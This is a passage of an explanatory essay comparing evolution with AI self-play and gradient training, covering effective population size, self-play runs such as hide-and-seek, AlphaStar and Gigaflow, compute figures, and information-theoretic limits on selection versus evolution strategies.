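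| Invertebrates | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vertebrates | 10⁴ to 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Humans | about 10⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

(Haploids have a threshold of 1/Ne, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

Later estimates mostly agree. Among the 120 eukaryotes that Lewin and Eyre‐Walker studied, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*) have a median Ne of 16 million, birds 99,000 and mammals 61,000. The green monkey has the lowest value, at 12,500. Some species fall outside the ranges, such as the house mouse, which Sung and colleagues put at 1.8 million.

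Bacteria are harder to assess. Bobay and Ochman (2018), in *Factors driving effective population size and pan-genome evolution in bacteria*, studied 153 prokaryotic species, inferring Ne mainly from how effectively selection had removed changes to proteins. Most of their estimates were between 10⁸ and 10⁹. The lowest was 3.8 million, for *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that lives in human airways. For the ocean microbe *Prochlorococcus marinus* they estimated about 10⁸, although perhaps 10¹³ or more of its cells are alive at once.

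One likely reason is that a few cells often found an entire bacterial population, so its members are mostly recent copies of one another. Another may be that when a mutation spreads, the rest of its genome spreads with it. If so, bacteria that exchange more DNA should have a larger effective population size (Ne), but Bobay and Ochman found little sign that they do. The estimates could also be too low. Biologists calculate Ne from genetic differences they assume are neutral, but in a very large population selection can act on differences with tiny effects, perhaps including these.

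### Lewontin's paradox

If Ne rose in step with N, the most abundant species would be far more genetically diverse than the rarest. In 1974 Richard Lewontin pointed out that they aren't, and biologists call the mismatch Lewontin's paradox. Leffler and colleagues compiled diversity for 167 species and found only an 800-fold range, from 0.01% of bases differing in the lynx to 8% in a sea squirt. Buffalo compared 172 animal species and found that their estimated numbers of individuals span 12 orders of magnitude, but their diversity spans only three.

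*Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* cites an estimated population of more than 10¹⁴ for the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* and a genetic diversity of about 0.01, although theory predicts more than 0.1. If the fly's mutation rate matches that of its close relative *Drosophila melanogaster*, that diversity implies an Ne of only about half a million.

Lewin and Eyre‐Walker estimated from 50 species that a tenfold increase in the number of individuals (N) raises Ne only 1.23 times. At that rate, a trillion times as many individuals would raise Ne about twelvefold. The true relationship is probably somewhat steeper, because the estimates of N are crude (Buffalo's figure for the lynx is about a hundred times too high) and random errors in them flatten the estimated slope. Even so, the slope would have to be many times steeper for Ne to grow in proportion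 to N.

Biologists disagree about the cause. Repeated population crashes would hold diversity down, particularly because large populations take longer to recover it. Lower mutation rates in large populations would also narrow the range of diversity across species, but Lewin and Eyre‐Walker found that differences in mutation rate explain little of the variation. *Lewontin's Paradox Resolved?* (Roberts, 2015) reported on a study which concluded that selection erases more diversity in larger populations. Buffalo tested that explanation using strong selection values measured in fruit flies, and it still fell far short. In many models, linked selection reduces diversity by a fixed proportion, so a tenfold larger population remains ten times more diverse. Only frequent sweeps by strongly beneficial mutations can break the link between diversity and population size, and Buffalo found that they would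 not reduce diversity enough.

Very large increases in the number of organisms bring only small increases in Ne, and for comparing searches this pattern matters more than the dispute over its cause.

### Did human ancestors nearly die out?

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new program, FitCoal, and inferred that our ancestors were reduced to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. They linked this to a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record and suggested that a new human species emerged around the same time. Genetic drift in a population that small, over nearly 5,000 generations, would have removed about 85% of its neutral variation.

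FitCoal works from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many variants appear in one copy in the sample, how many in two, and so on. Very different histories can produce nearly the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, found a history with only a mild decline whose tally closely matched that of the bottleneck. When they simulated genomes from this milder history, Relate and MSMC2 roughly recovered it, but FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck that was not in the simulation. They also noted that Hu and colleagues found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a bottleneck 900,000 years ago should appear in both.

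Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, directly compared models with and without the bottleneck and found that the one with it fits the data worse. These objections make the claim of 1,280 ancestors doubtful, though they don't show that the population was large.

Every reconstruction of past Ne faces a further difficulty, because populations that separated and later merged can look exactly like one population that changed size if the method assumes that everyone mated at random. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, argue that modern humans descend from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of our ancestry. Their model does contain a severe bottleneck, but it comes just after the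 separation and affects only the larger contributor.

Whichever history is right, the long-term human Ne remains around 10⁴, and most mammals have values in the tens of thousands. At least the later part of the search that led to humans therefore took place in small effective populations, where selection was weak. In a population with an Ne of 10,000, drift largely determines the fate of any mutation that changes reproductive success by less than about 1 part in 20,000. Selection could still change brains considerably, because many genes affect a trait such as brain size, and selection on the whole trait can shift it even when drift determines the fate of many of the individual variants.

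These estimates describe the recent past, however. The earliest vertebrates may have had larger effective populations, and their single-celled ancestors almost certainly did.

### What Ne does not measure

Ne measures drift, not the number of trials. The population that alternates between a million and a thousand has an Ne of 9,900, but in nine generations out of ten it still produces a million new individuals, each a trial. The number of births determines whether a rare combination of mutations ever arises, while Ne determines whether the population is likely to keep it. That is why the estimate that life could find about four simultaneous changes used the total count of cells.

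The relevant Ne also depends on the timescale. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 3,000 generations to spread, so only population crashes within that period can stop it. The Ne that biologists infer from genetic diversity also reflects much older crashes. For a species that is abundant now, it may therefore understate how well selection works on strongly beneficial mutations.

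There is also no single Ne for the biosphere. The formulas assume that a successful mutation can spread to every member of the population, and a mutation in a beetle can't spread to a monkey. The effective sizes of all species therefore can't be added together to give one Ne. The boundaries between species are less clear in bacteria, which acquire genes from other species. Bobay and Ochman note that genomes sharing the name *Prochlorococcus* can be as little as 66% identical. Animals exchange genes between species much less often, so an improvement in one lineage's nervous system normally passes only to its own descendants. Having many species does provide separate attempts, so if one lineage fails to evolve a better brain, another still might.

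## How large are self-play training runs?

Self-play runs produce huge numbers of games, usually from only a few agents. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI, one network played hundreds of millions of episodes against itself. The researchers recorded how much play came before each new strategy appeared.

### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. An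 agent that strays too far from the play area loses 10 points. Agents get no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

The agents learned to use both anyway, in six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far | Frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | from the start | – |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million | 6 billion |
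| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and climb in | about 100 million | 24 billion |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110–132 million | 26–32 billion |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | about 380 million | 91 billion |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | more than 380 million | more than 91 billion |

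The frame counts are 240 times the episode counts. The fourth stage has a range because the paper's successive milestones add up to about 110 million episodes, while its analysis of scale gives 132.3 million.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to end the contest. Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground. If the agent grips the box it is standing on while pushing, the box moves too.

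The network had 1.6 million weights and took 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. At the same speed, it would have needed about four days to reach the fifth. Each update used a batch of 64,000 chunks of play, each 10 time steps long. With batches of 32,000, training took only slightly more episodes but more hours. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence. OpenAI says on its page about the experiment that they failed within the allotted number of episodes, so a longer run might have succeeded.

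The amount of play needed depends a lot on the set-up. During training, a second network estimates how well each agent is likely to do from its current position. Baker and colleagues gave this network information about the whole arena. When they restricted it to what the agent itself could see, training never got past ramp use on the same computing budget. In another game, where hiders guard food, the hiders learned after about 70 billion samples to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Removing a penalty for standing near the outer wall halved the number of samples needed, and applying the penalty throughout the episode doubled it. A figure like 132 million episodes therefore applies to one game with one set of rules and doesn't measure how hard it is to discover ramps in general.

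We can roughly estimate how many versions of the network played those 132 million episodes. In each round of training, machines played episodes with the current weights until they filled a buffer of 320,000 chunks, or 3.2 million time steps, and the program then made 60 small updates to the weights. The 31.7 billion frames would fill the buffer about 10,000 times. There were probably more rounds than that, because the program could use a chunk in up to four rounds and each player in an episode produced its own chunks. Allowing for both gives at most about 240,000 rounds. If the machines switched to the new weights after each round, each version played at least several hundred episodes on average, and perhaps more than ten thousand.

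### What "population" means in self-play

A training program that runs ten thousand games at once usually runs ten thousand copies of the same weights, like a clone spread over many habitats. Each copy is in a different situation, so each game adds some information about how good the weights are. The program then pools the games and makes one update that changes every copy, so a copy that plays a good move doesn't leave more descendants than the others.

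To compare self-play with evolution, we have to count sets of weights as candidates. A distinct learner is a set of weights that the program updates separately. A stored opponent is a copy of a learner saved earlier in training. It no longer learns, but it still affects which new weights do well, as a predator that had stopped evolving would still affect its prey.

Hide-and-seek had one learner in this sense, since hiders and seekers shared their weights and Baker and colleagues describe no stored opponents. They also tried giving each agent its own weights, and all six stages still appeared, but only after more play. Separate networks probably learned more slowly because each learned only from its own agent's experience rather than every agent's.

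Counting every successive version of a learner as a candidate gives much larger numbers. These versions resemble generations in a single line of descent more than individuals alive at the same time. Each differs only slightly from the last, and the program doesn't usually compare it with alternatives before producing the next.

### The game-playing runs of 2017 to 2021

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game. It always played against the newest version of itself. The chess network played 44 million games over 700,000 updates, or about 63 games per update. Epoch AI's table of AI models lists 5,064 chips for AlphaZero. 5,000 of them only played games.

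OpenAI Five (2019) played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for territory. It also trained a single network, which played about 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against past versions. OpenAI put the total at 45,000 years of play in ten months, equivalent to 54,000 games running day and night at normal speed.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar (2019), its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, using a league with 12 learners, according to a DeepMind description quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Three were "main exploiters", which look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six were "league exploiters", which look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Each learner trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44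 days, and by the end the league had saved almost 900 distinct players. AlphaStar wasn't trained purely by self-play, because its learners began by imitating human games.

DeepMind's Capture the Flag project (2018) trained 30 agents at once, the most of any run in this group, and each agent played about 450,000 games. At five minutes a game, that is roughly four years of play per agent. These agents are also the closest of the group to a biological population. An agent that did much worse than another could copy the better agent's weights and the settings that controlled its learning, and the program then changed some of those settings at random.

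XLand (2021) varied the game as well as the opponents. DeepMind generated worlds and goals automatically and trained small populations of agents over five generations. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

The table lists these runs, along with hide-and-seek and Gigaflow, a driving system that Apple researchers described in 2025, all counted by the same rule. The FLOP figures come from Epoch AI, except for Gigaflow's.

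| Run | Distinct learners | Stored opponents | Parallel copies | Games or simulated years | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | 1 per game | none | thousands | 44 million games (chess) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Capture the Flag (2018) | 30 | none | thousands | 450,000 games per learner | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hide-and-seek (2019) | 1 | none described | not stated | 380 million episodes by stage 5 | no estimate |
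| OpenAI Five (2019) | 1 | past versions, in about 20% of games | equal to about 54,000 games at normal speed | 45,000 years | 6.7 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 12 | almost 900 | 16,000 games per learner | 44 days of training per learner | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| XLand (2021) | a small population per generation | not stated | not stated | 700,000 different games per agent | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Gigaflow (2025) | 1 | none | 38,400 worlds, up to 150 road users in each | 9,500 years | at most about 2 × 10²¹ |

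The computation figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes that papers often don't report training computation directly, so others have to estimate it from the hardware or the size of the network. Another comment on the LessWrong post puts AlphaStar at 6 × 10²² FLOP, and attributes a higher figure of 2 × 10²³ to confusing TPU chips with the boards that carry them. The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the differences between runs.

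Self-play training runs have few learners. Even counting every saved player, AlphaStar's league had fewer than a thousand members, which is smaller than the 1,280 breeding humans in the disputed bottleneck that Hu and colleagues inferred. The league's members also descended from only a few starting networks.

### Self-play driving since 2025

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented large run since the game-playing runs of several years ago. The run trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator built to run many small worlds at once. It used a single server with eight GPUs. Each GPU handled 4,800 worlds with up to 150 road users each, for a total of up to 5.8 million road users at once. They all shared one network with about six million weights.

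In under ten days these drivers covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. The training program processed more than a trillion transitions, each a single step by a single driver. Training used no recordings of human driving, and the reward came mainly from reaching goals without crashing or breaking traffic rules. The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three independent driving benchmarks. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but the researchers didn't test it on real roads.

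Many of the trillion transitions add little information. Once the drivers are competent, they spend most of their time driving straight between junctions in ordinary traffic, and training on these stretches hardly changes the weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the transitions as uninformative and trained on the rest. The 38,400 worlds were also repetitive, because the simulator made them all by randomly stretching, shearing and flipping eight maps with 136 kilometres of road in total.

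Gigaflow made eight updates a second during its training phases. At that rate, ten days of nonstop training would have produced fewer than seven million versions of the network, and the actual number was lower because the program alternated training with driving. Even if every version counts as a candidate, Gigaflow had fewer candidates than there are road users on a busy day, and all of them belonged to one line of descent.

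Gigaflow is harder to classify because its drivers don't all behave alike. The simulator gives each driver its own settings, including the type and size of its vehicle and its penalties for things like running a red light. Some drivers are cautious, many will run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy is given a driver's own settings but not those of the others, so it has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. *SHRED* (2026), which trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with separate dynamics and rewards, attributes Gigaflow's diversity mostly to such settings within one shared network.

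Gigaflow's settings make the same weights drive cautiously or aggressively, much as phenotypic plasticity lets one genome produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions. A water flea, for example, grows a protective helmet if it smells predators. The settings give the learner a wider range of opponents without adding any candidates, so the program can't keep the cautious driver's weights and drop the aggressive one's.

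Several projects in 2026 built on this work without matching its size:

- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for 10¹¹ agent steps, about a tenth of Gigaflow's total.
- *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies meant for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. They fell short of Gigaflow on the benchmarks, and the paper lists scale among the main challenges ahead.
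- *TerraZero* (2026) still treats Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving.

Simulation speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), recent simulators exceed hundreds of thousands of steps per second, and Gigaflow's rate, including training, works out to about 1.2 million. Companies, and researchers in other fields, may have done larger runs without publishing them.

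### Why self-play has no effective population size

The table doesn't list an Ne for each run because Ne measures how quickly chance shifts gene frequencies, which requires a population with several variants that individuals pass on in varying numbers. A run with one learner has a single set of weights, which the program repeatedly edits. If we treated it as a haploid population of one, under the usual formula it would lose all its variation every generation, so selection could have no effect. AlphaZero improved anyway because each new version was a deliberate modification of the last, not a random draw from existing variants.

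The closest thing to genetic drift in self-play is noise in the updates. Each update uses a limited batch of games, and luck in those games pushes the weights in directions that don't help. A larger batch averages out more of this luck, roughly as a larger Ne makes gene frequencies steadier. The failure of the small batches in hide-and-seek could be a kind of drift barrier, where the advantage of locking a ramp was too small to show through the noise. But this is a guess, because Baker and colleagues didn't measure the noise, and small batches can slow training for other reasons.

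The analogy also fails in two ways. A larger population usually holds more variants as well as making selection among them more reliable, whereas a larger batch only reduces the noise in evaluating one set of weights. Drift can also remove a useful variant permanently, while a later training update can reverse a bad update. Storing opponents widens this second difference, because a saved player in AlphaStar's league can't die out by chance.

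Capture the Flag is the only run in the table for which something like Ne makes sense. Its less successful agents copied more successful ones, with random changes to the settings they inherited, so the run had variation, inheritance and selection. Its Ne could hardly have been more than about 30. A clonal population of that size loses at least a thirtieth of its neutral variation in every round of copying, which would be a severe handicap for a species. The loss presumably mattered less here because each agent also learned from its own games between rounds, so selection had to supply only part of the improvement.

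### Self-play beside language models

Around 2019, self-play was among the largest uses of computation in AI. AlphaStar was trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Epoch AI estimates for any earlier system in its table. Seven months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Nearly all the growth in training computation since then has gone to language models, which learn mostly from text written by people rather than from self-play.

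| System | Date | Training FLOP | Multiple of AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 190 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3,200 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4,500 |

xAI's Grok 4 has the largest estimate in the table, which runs to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, each trained with at least 90 times as much compute as AlphaStar. Self-play runs got smaller, and DeepMind's two big game-playing systems of 2021, XLand's agent and Student of Games, each used less compute than AlphaStar had. Epoch AI has no estimate for GPT-5 and several other leading models, so the largest language-model run of 2025 may have been bigger than the table suggests.

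Gigaflow isn't in Epoch AI's table, but its hardware puts an upper limit on its training compute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran it on eight Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision common in AI training. Ten days with all eight chips at that speed comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the real figure must be lower because no program keeps its chips fully busy. The estimate for Grok 4 is more than 200,000 times this limit.

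The difference in cost is just as large. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report costs of under $5 per million kilometres, so the full 1.6 billion kilometres cost less than $8,000. Epoch AI says training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that includes the cost of running models for customers.

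Training Gigaflow takes so little compute mainly because its network is tiny, with only six million weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 29,000 times as many, and every weight adds to the arithmetic for each training step. A small network can therefore be trained on thousands of years of experience with one server, while a large language model needs a data centre for a single pass through its text.

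## How much is learned per trial by selection and by gradient training?

Gigaflow learned to drive in fewer than seven million updates to one network. That is a small search only if an update adds about as little information to the network as a generation adds to a species' genome. Geneticists have been trying since the 1960s to measure, in bits, how much a generation can add.

### One bit per generation

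A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Take an asexual population of constant size in which every organism has two offspring and half of all offspring die before breeding. If genes alone decide which half dies, the best variant loses none of its offspring, so its share of the population doubles every generation, which is the fastest it can grow. A variant that starts in 1 organism out of 1,024 then takes over in ten generations. Picking one possibility out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection has supplied one bit per generation.

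Larger families raise the limit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a LessWrong post, uses the example of couples with 16 children each. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can breed, so selection can pick one child in eight, which is 3 bits. For couples with b children, the limit is log₂(b/2) bits, which gives the one bit in the example above when b is four.

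The human lineage has had about 240,000 generations since it split from chimpanzees, assuming six million years at 25 years per generation. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and *Generation Length* cites an average age of 24.6 for chimpanzee parents. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about the size of a 5,000-word plain-text file. That would be enough to specify exactly 120,000 of the genome's three billion DNA letters.

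Using other dates for the split doesn't change the 30-kilobyte estimate much. *Generation Length* favours a split 7 to 8 million years ago, and *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* assumes 7 million years at 20 years per generation, which gives 350,000 generations and about 44 kilobytes. The assumption that genes decide which half of all offspring survive matters far more. Many deaths are accidents that no gene could have prevented, and much of selection goes into removing harmful mutations. The 30 kilobytes also have to cover every trait, including immunity, digestion and the brain.

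Haldane reached a similar limit in 1957 by counting deaths. For a better gene variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one have to die or fail to breed. Haldane found that the total number of these deaths hardly depends on the strength of selection, because weak selection kills fewer carriers per generation but takes more generations. The total is typically about 30 times the population size. If a species can spare a tenth of its members this way each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, and the human lineage has had time for only 800 replacements since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. But human and chimpanzee genomes differ at some 35 million single letters. In 1968, Kimura took a mismatch of this kind as evidence that most changes in DNA spread by drift rather than selection.

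Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used Haldane's cost of selection to show that the rate at which a population gains information is proportional to the fitness it loses during replacements. In the simplest case, a variant that spreads from a share p of the population to all of it requires ln(1/p) deaths per member and supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so each bit requires about 0.69 deaths per member. Kimura estimated that a species actually undergoes 0.199 such deaths per member per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period at around 10⁸ bits, or 12 megabytes.

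### What sex changes

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a 1995 proof that the limit of log₂(b/2) also holds for sexual species. Worden counts only information that shows up in the organism. For example, a species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. In practice, he expects evolution to run well below the limit. His example is an improvement that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. A population won't find all 40 bits at once, so he splits the improvement into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population, so all ten take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

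The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model, each genome has L letters, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex and something like √L with recombination, which is thousands of good letters for L = 10⁸.

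In a population of random genomes, the number of good letters averages L/2 with a standard deviation of √L/2. Removing the worse half raises the average by 0.8 of a standard deviation, or 0.4√L, which is 4,000 letters when L is 10⁸. An asexual population also gets this first gain, but it soon consists of copies of the few best genomes, and further gains then depend on new mutations. In a sexual population, children inherit different halves of two good parents' genomes, so some are better than either parent. This keeps restoring the variation that selection uses up. One death can also remove many bad letters at once.

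In the sense used so far, a gain of 4,000 good letters is only about half a bit of information, summed over all positions, because it raises the share of good letters at each position only from 50% to 50.004%. But information grows with the square of the bias. If the bias keeps growing at a similar pace, the sexual population starts out behind the asexual limit but gains a few dozen bits over ten generations, where the limit would allow ten.

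Worden replies that MacKay's fitness function is absurd, because a protein's folding isn't a sum of separate contributions from its letters, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness is at least a product rather than a sum. The point about products is weaker than it looks, because when the less fit half dies, only the ranking of individuals matters, and ranking them by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The point about parts that work only together is stronger, because a child who inherits half of such a combination from each parent may get nothing useful. Recombination therefore helps more with a trait like height, which thousands of variants each shift a little, much as in MacKay's model, than with a new enzyme.

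Worden's example also depends on its ten stages happening in order. If some stages don't rely on the others, a sexual population can spread them at the same time in different individuals and combine them later, which an asexual population can't do.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik's *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) measures the information selection supplies by comparing where a population ends up under selection with where mutation and drift alone would have taken it. If selection fixes the letters at 10 positions and leaves the rest to chance, it has supplied 20 bits, two for each letter. The measure also covers selection that only makes good letters somewhat more likely, which supplies less information per position, but perhaps over many more positions.

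They prove that the information gained in a generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. If half the offspring die on merit, C is one bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, because selection chooses two parents for every child. Kimura and Worden's limit amounts to C alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of N or 2N. The connection between fitness and information is a general one. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, shows that the variance in fitness is itself a measure of the information a population acquires about its environment.

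The factor of N appears because each generation fills N places, and the choice of variant for each place can add up to C bits. Under strong selection, most of these choices repeat one another. In the extreme case, only carriers of one new mutation breed, so every place goes to the same variant and the population gains one bit per unit of C. Under weak selection, the choices are closer to independent, and Hledík and colleagues show that a single gene can then gain up to N bits per unit of C. Few real cases get near this limit, partly because some selection changes how a variant's frequency rises and falls without changing whether the variant finally spreads.

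Selection can maintain a lot of information across many genes even when it acts weakly on each one. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 haploid organisms with 1,000 positions, where each good variant raised fitness by 1%. That is below the 2.5% at which drift begins to dominate in so small a population. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits of information at each position but 88 bits in total, and this required hardly any variation in fitness.

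The new limit hardly constrains human evolution. With an effective population of 10,000 and C at only 0.03, Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could specify 10% of the genome in about a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that would come to 18 megabytes, 600 times the simple estimate of 30 kilobytes. The researchers don't believe selection achieved this, since some of it was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains. The true figure could lie almost anywhere below 18 megabytes, so 30 kilobytes is a fair estimate only if selection acted on one thing at a time.

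Preserving information also requires selection. The LessWrong post argues that one bit of selection per generation can remove about one harmful mutation, and that at 10⁻⁸ mutations per letter this protects about 10⁸ letters. It concludes that the DNA specifying a human fits into 25 megabytes. In *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?*, another copy of the discussion, a commenter objects that the post first uses bits to measure the power to eliminate possibilities, then uses them to measure storage. Hledík and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion also depends on selection being strong. Strong selection preserves about 0.7/μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the mutation rate, or roughly 9 megabytes at 10⁻⁸. Weak selection with free recombination preserves up to about N/μ, which for humans is far more than the genome could hold.

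If a population of 10,000 produces 20,000 offspring each generation and the less fit half die, the old limit allows a gain of one bit per generation, or 0.00005 bits per birth. The new limit allows at most 20,000 bits, or one per birth.

### What a gradient step gets from a game

A gradient step can turn a bare win or loss into an adjustment for every weight because the training program knows exactly how the player works. A common way of using this knowledge is the policy gradient, which estimates the uphill direction for the weights as the average, over many games, of

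Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

At each step t the agent observed sₜ and chose the action aₜ, and π is the probability the network gave that choice. ∇ is the slope with respect to every weight, so the term after the multiplication sign shows which small changes to the weights would have made the action more likely. Aₜ is how much better the game went after the action than the program predicted. If the game went better than predicted, the program shifts the weights to make the action more likely, and if it went worse, less likely.

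Computing the slopes takes no extra games. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network's arithmetic and finds the slope for every weight, using a few times as much computation as running the network once. For one agent in an episode of hide-and-seek, the program can compute up to 240 sets of slopes, one for each step, and multiply each set by an estimate of how well that step turned out.

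Selection has no equivalent way to trace a death back to the decision that caused it, or that decision back to a gene. When an animal starves, every gene it carried loses a copy, including the ones that gave it good eyesight. A gene's effect shows only in the average over many animals that carry it alongside different genes, and recombination helps by producing those different combinations.

### Evolution strategies

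Evolution strategies train a neural network without this knowledge of its workings, and so allow a fairly direct test of what it is worth. At each update the program makes n copies of the network, changes every weight in each copy by a small random amount, and scores the copies. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

estimated gradient = (1/(nσ)) × Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

Here θ is the list of current weights, εᵢ the list of random numbers for copy i, σ the size of the changes, and F the score. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives nearly the same rule, but with scores rescaled so that only relative performance counts. The program blends all the copies into one set of weights, so the method is more like a population that mates completely at random than a population of competing clones.

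The trouble is that a random change to a million weights points almost entirely sideways. A copy's score shows how far its changes went uphill, but the program has no way to separate the useful part from the rest, so it moves along all of it. Suppose the score changes in a straight line over distances as small as σ, and the program subtracts the original network's score from each copy's. For a network with d weights, the variance of the estimate then works out at

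(d + 1)/n × (the squared length of the true gradient)

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the same factor for a table of weights with m rows and n columns, where d = m × n. For hide-and-seek's 1.6 million weights, the program would need about 1.6 million copies to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. With fewer copies it still makes progress, but the fraction each step achieves of what a step along the exact gradient would is only about the number of copies divided by d.

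MacKay's model has the same difficulty. With 10⁸ letters and 10,000 parents, selection changes the share of good letters at each position by 0.004 percentage points in the first generation, while drift changes it by about half a point, over a hundred times as much. The population still improves because selection raises the share at every position, while drift raises it at some and lowers it at others, so drift's effects mostly cancel. Similarly, a noisy gradient estimate can be wrong about nearly every individual weight and still point in a direction that improves overall performance.

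### How large the penalty is in practice

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) found that evolution strategies can learn with far fewer steps of simulation than the formula predicts. It compared them with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated robots, and counted the steps each needed to reach TRPO's final score. For a swimming robot, evolution strategies needed 1.4 million steps and TRPO needed 4.6 million. For a two-legged walker, evolution strategies needed 38 million steps, about eight times TRPO's 4.8 million. The networks had several thousand weights, so the formula would suggest that evolution strategies need thousands of times as many steps as TRPO.

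Part of the explanation is that the formula compares evolution strategies with an exact gradient, whereas a policy gradient is a noisy estimate. It learns by trying random actions, and in a long game it's hard to tell which of hundreds of actions affected the result, so the noise tends to grow with the length of the game. An evolution strategy draws its random numbers once per copy, so a longer game adds no further random choices. The number of weights also overstates how hard the problem is. If half the weights hardly affect behaviour, errors in those weights hardly affect the score, even though the formula counts them in full.

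In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from text. For years, most researchers had assumed that evolution strategies couldn't work at the size of modern language models. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the 2025 results as competitive with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematical reasoning, and tests whether models trained this way find at least one right answer more often when they can make several attempts.

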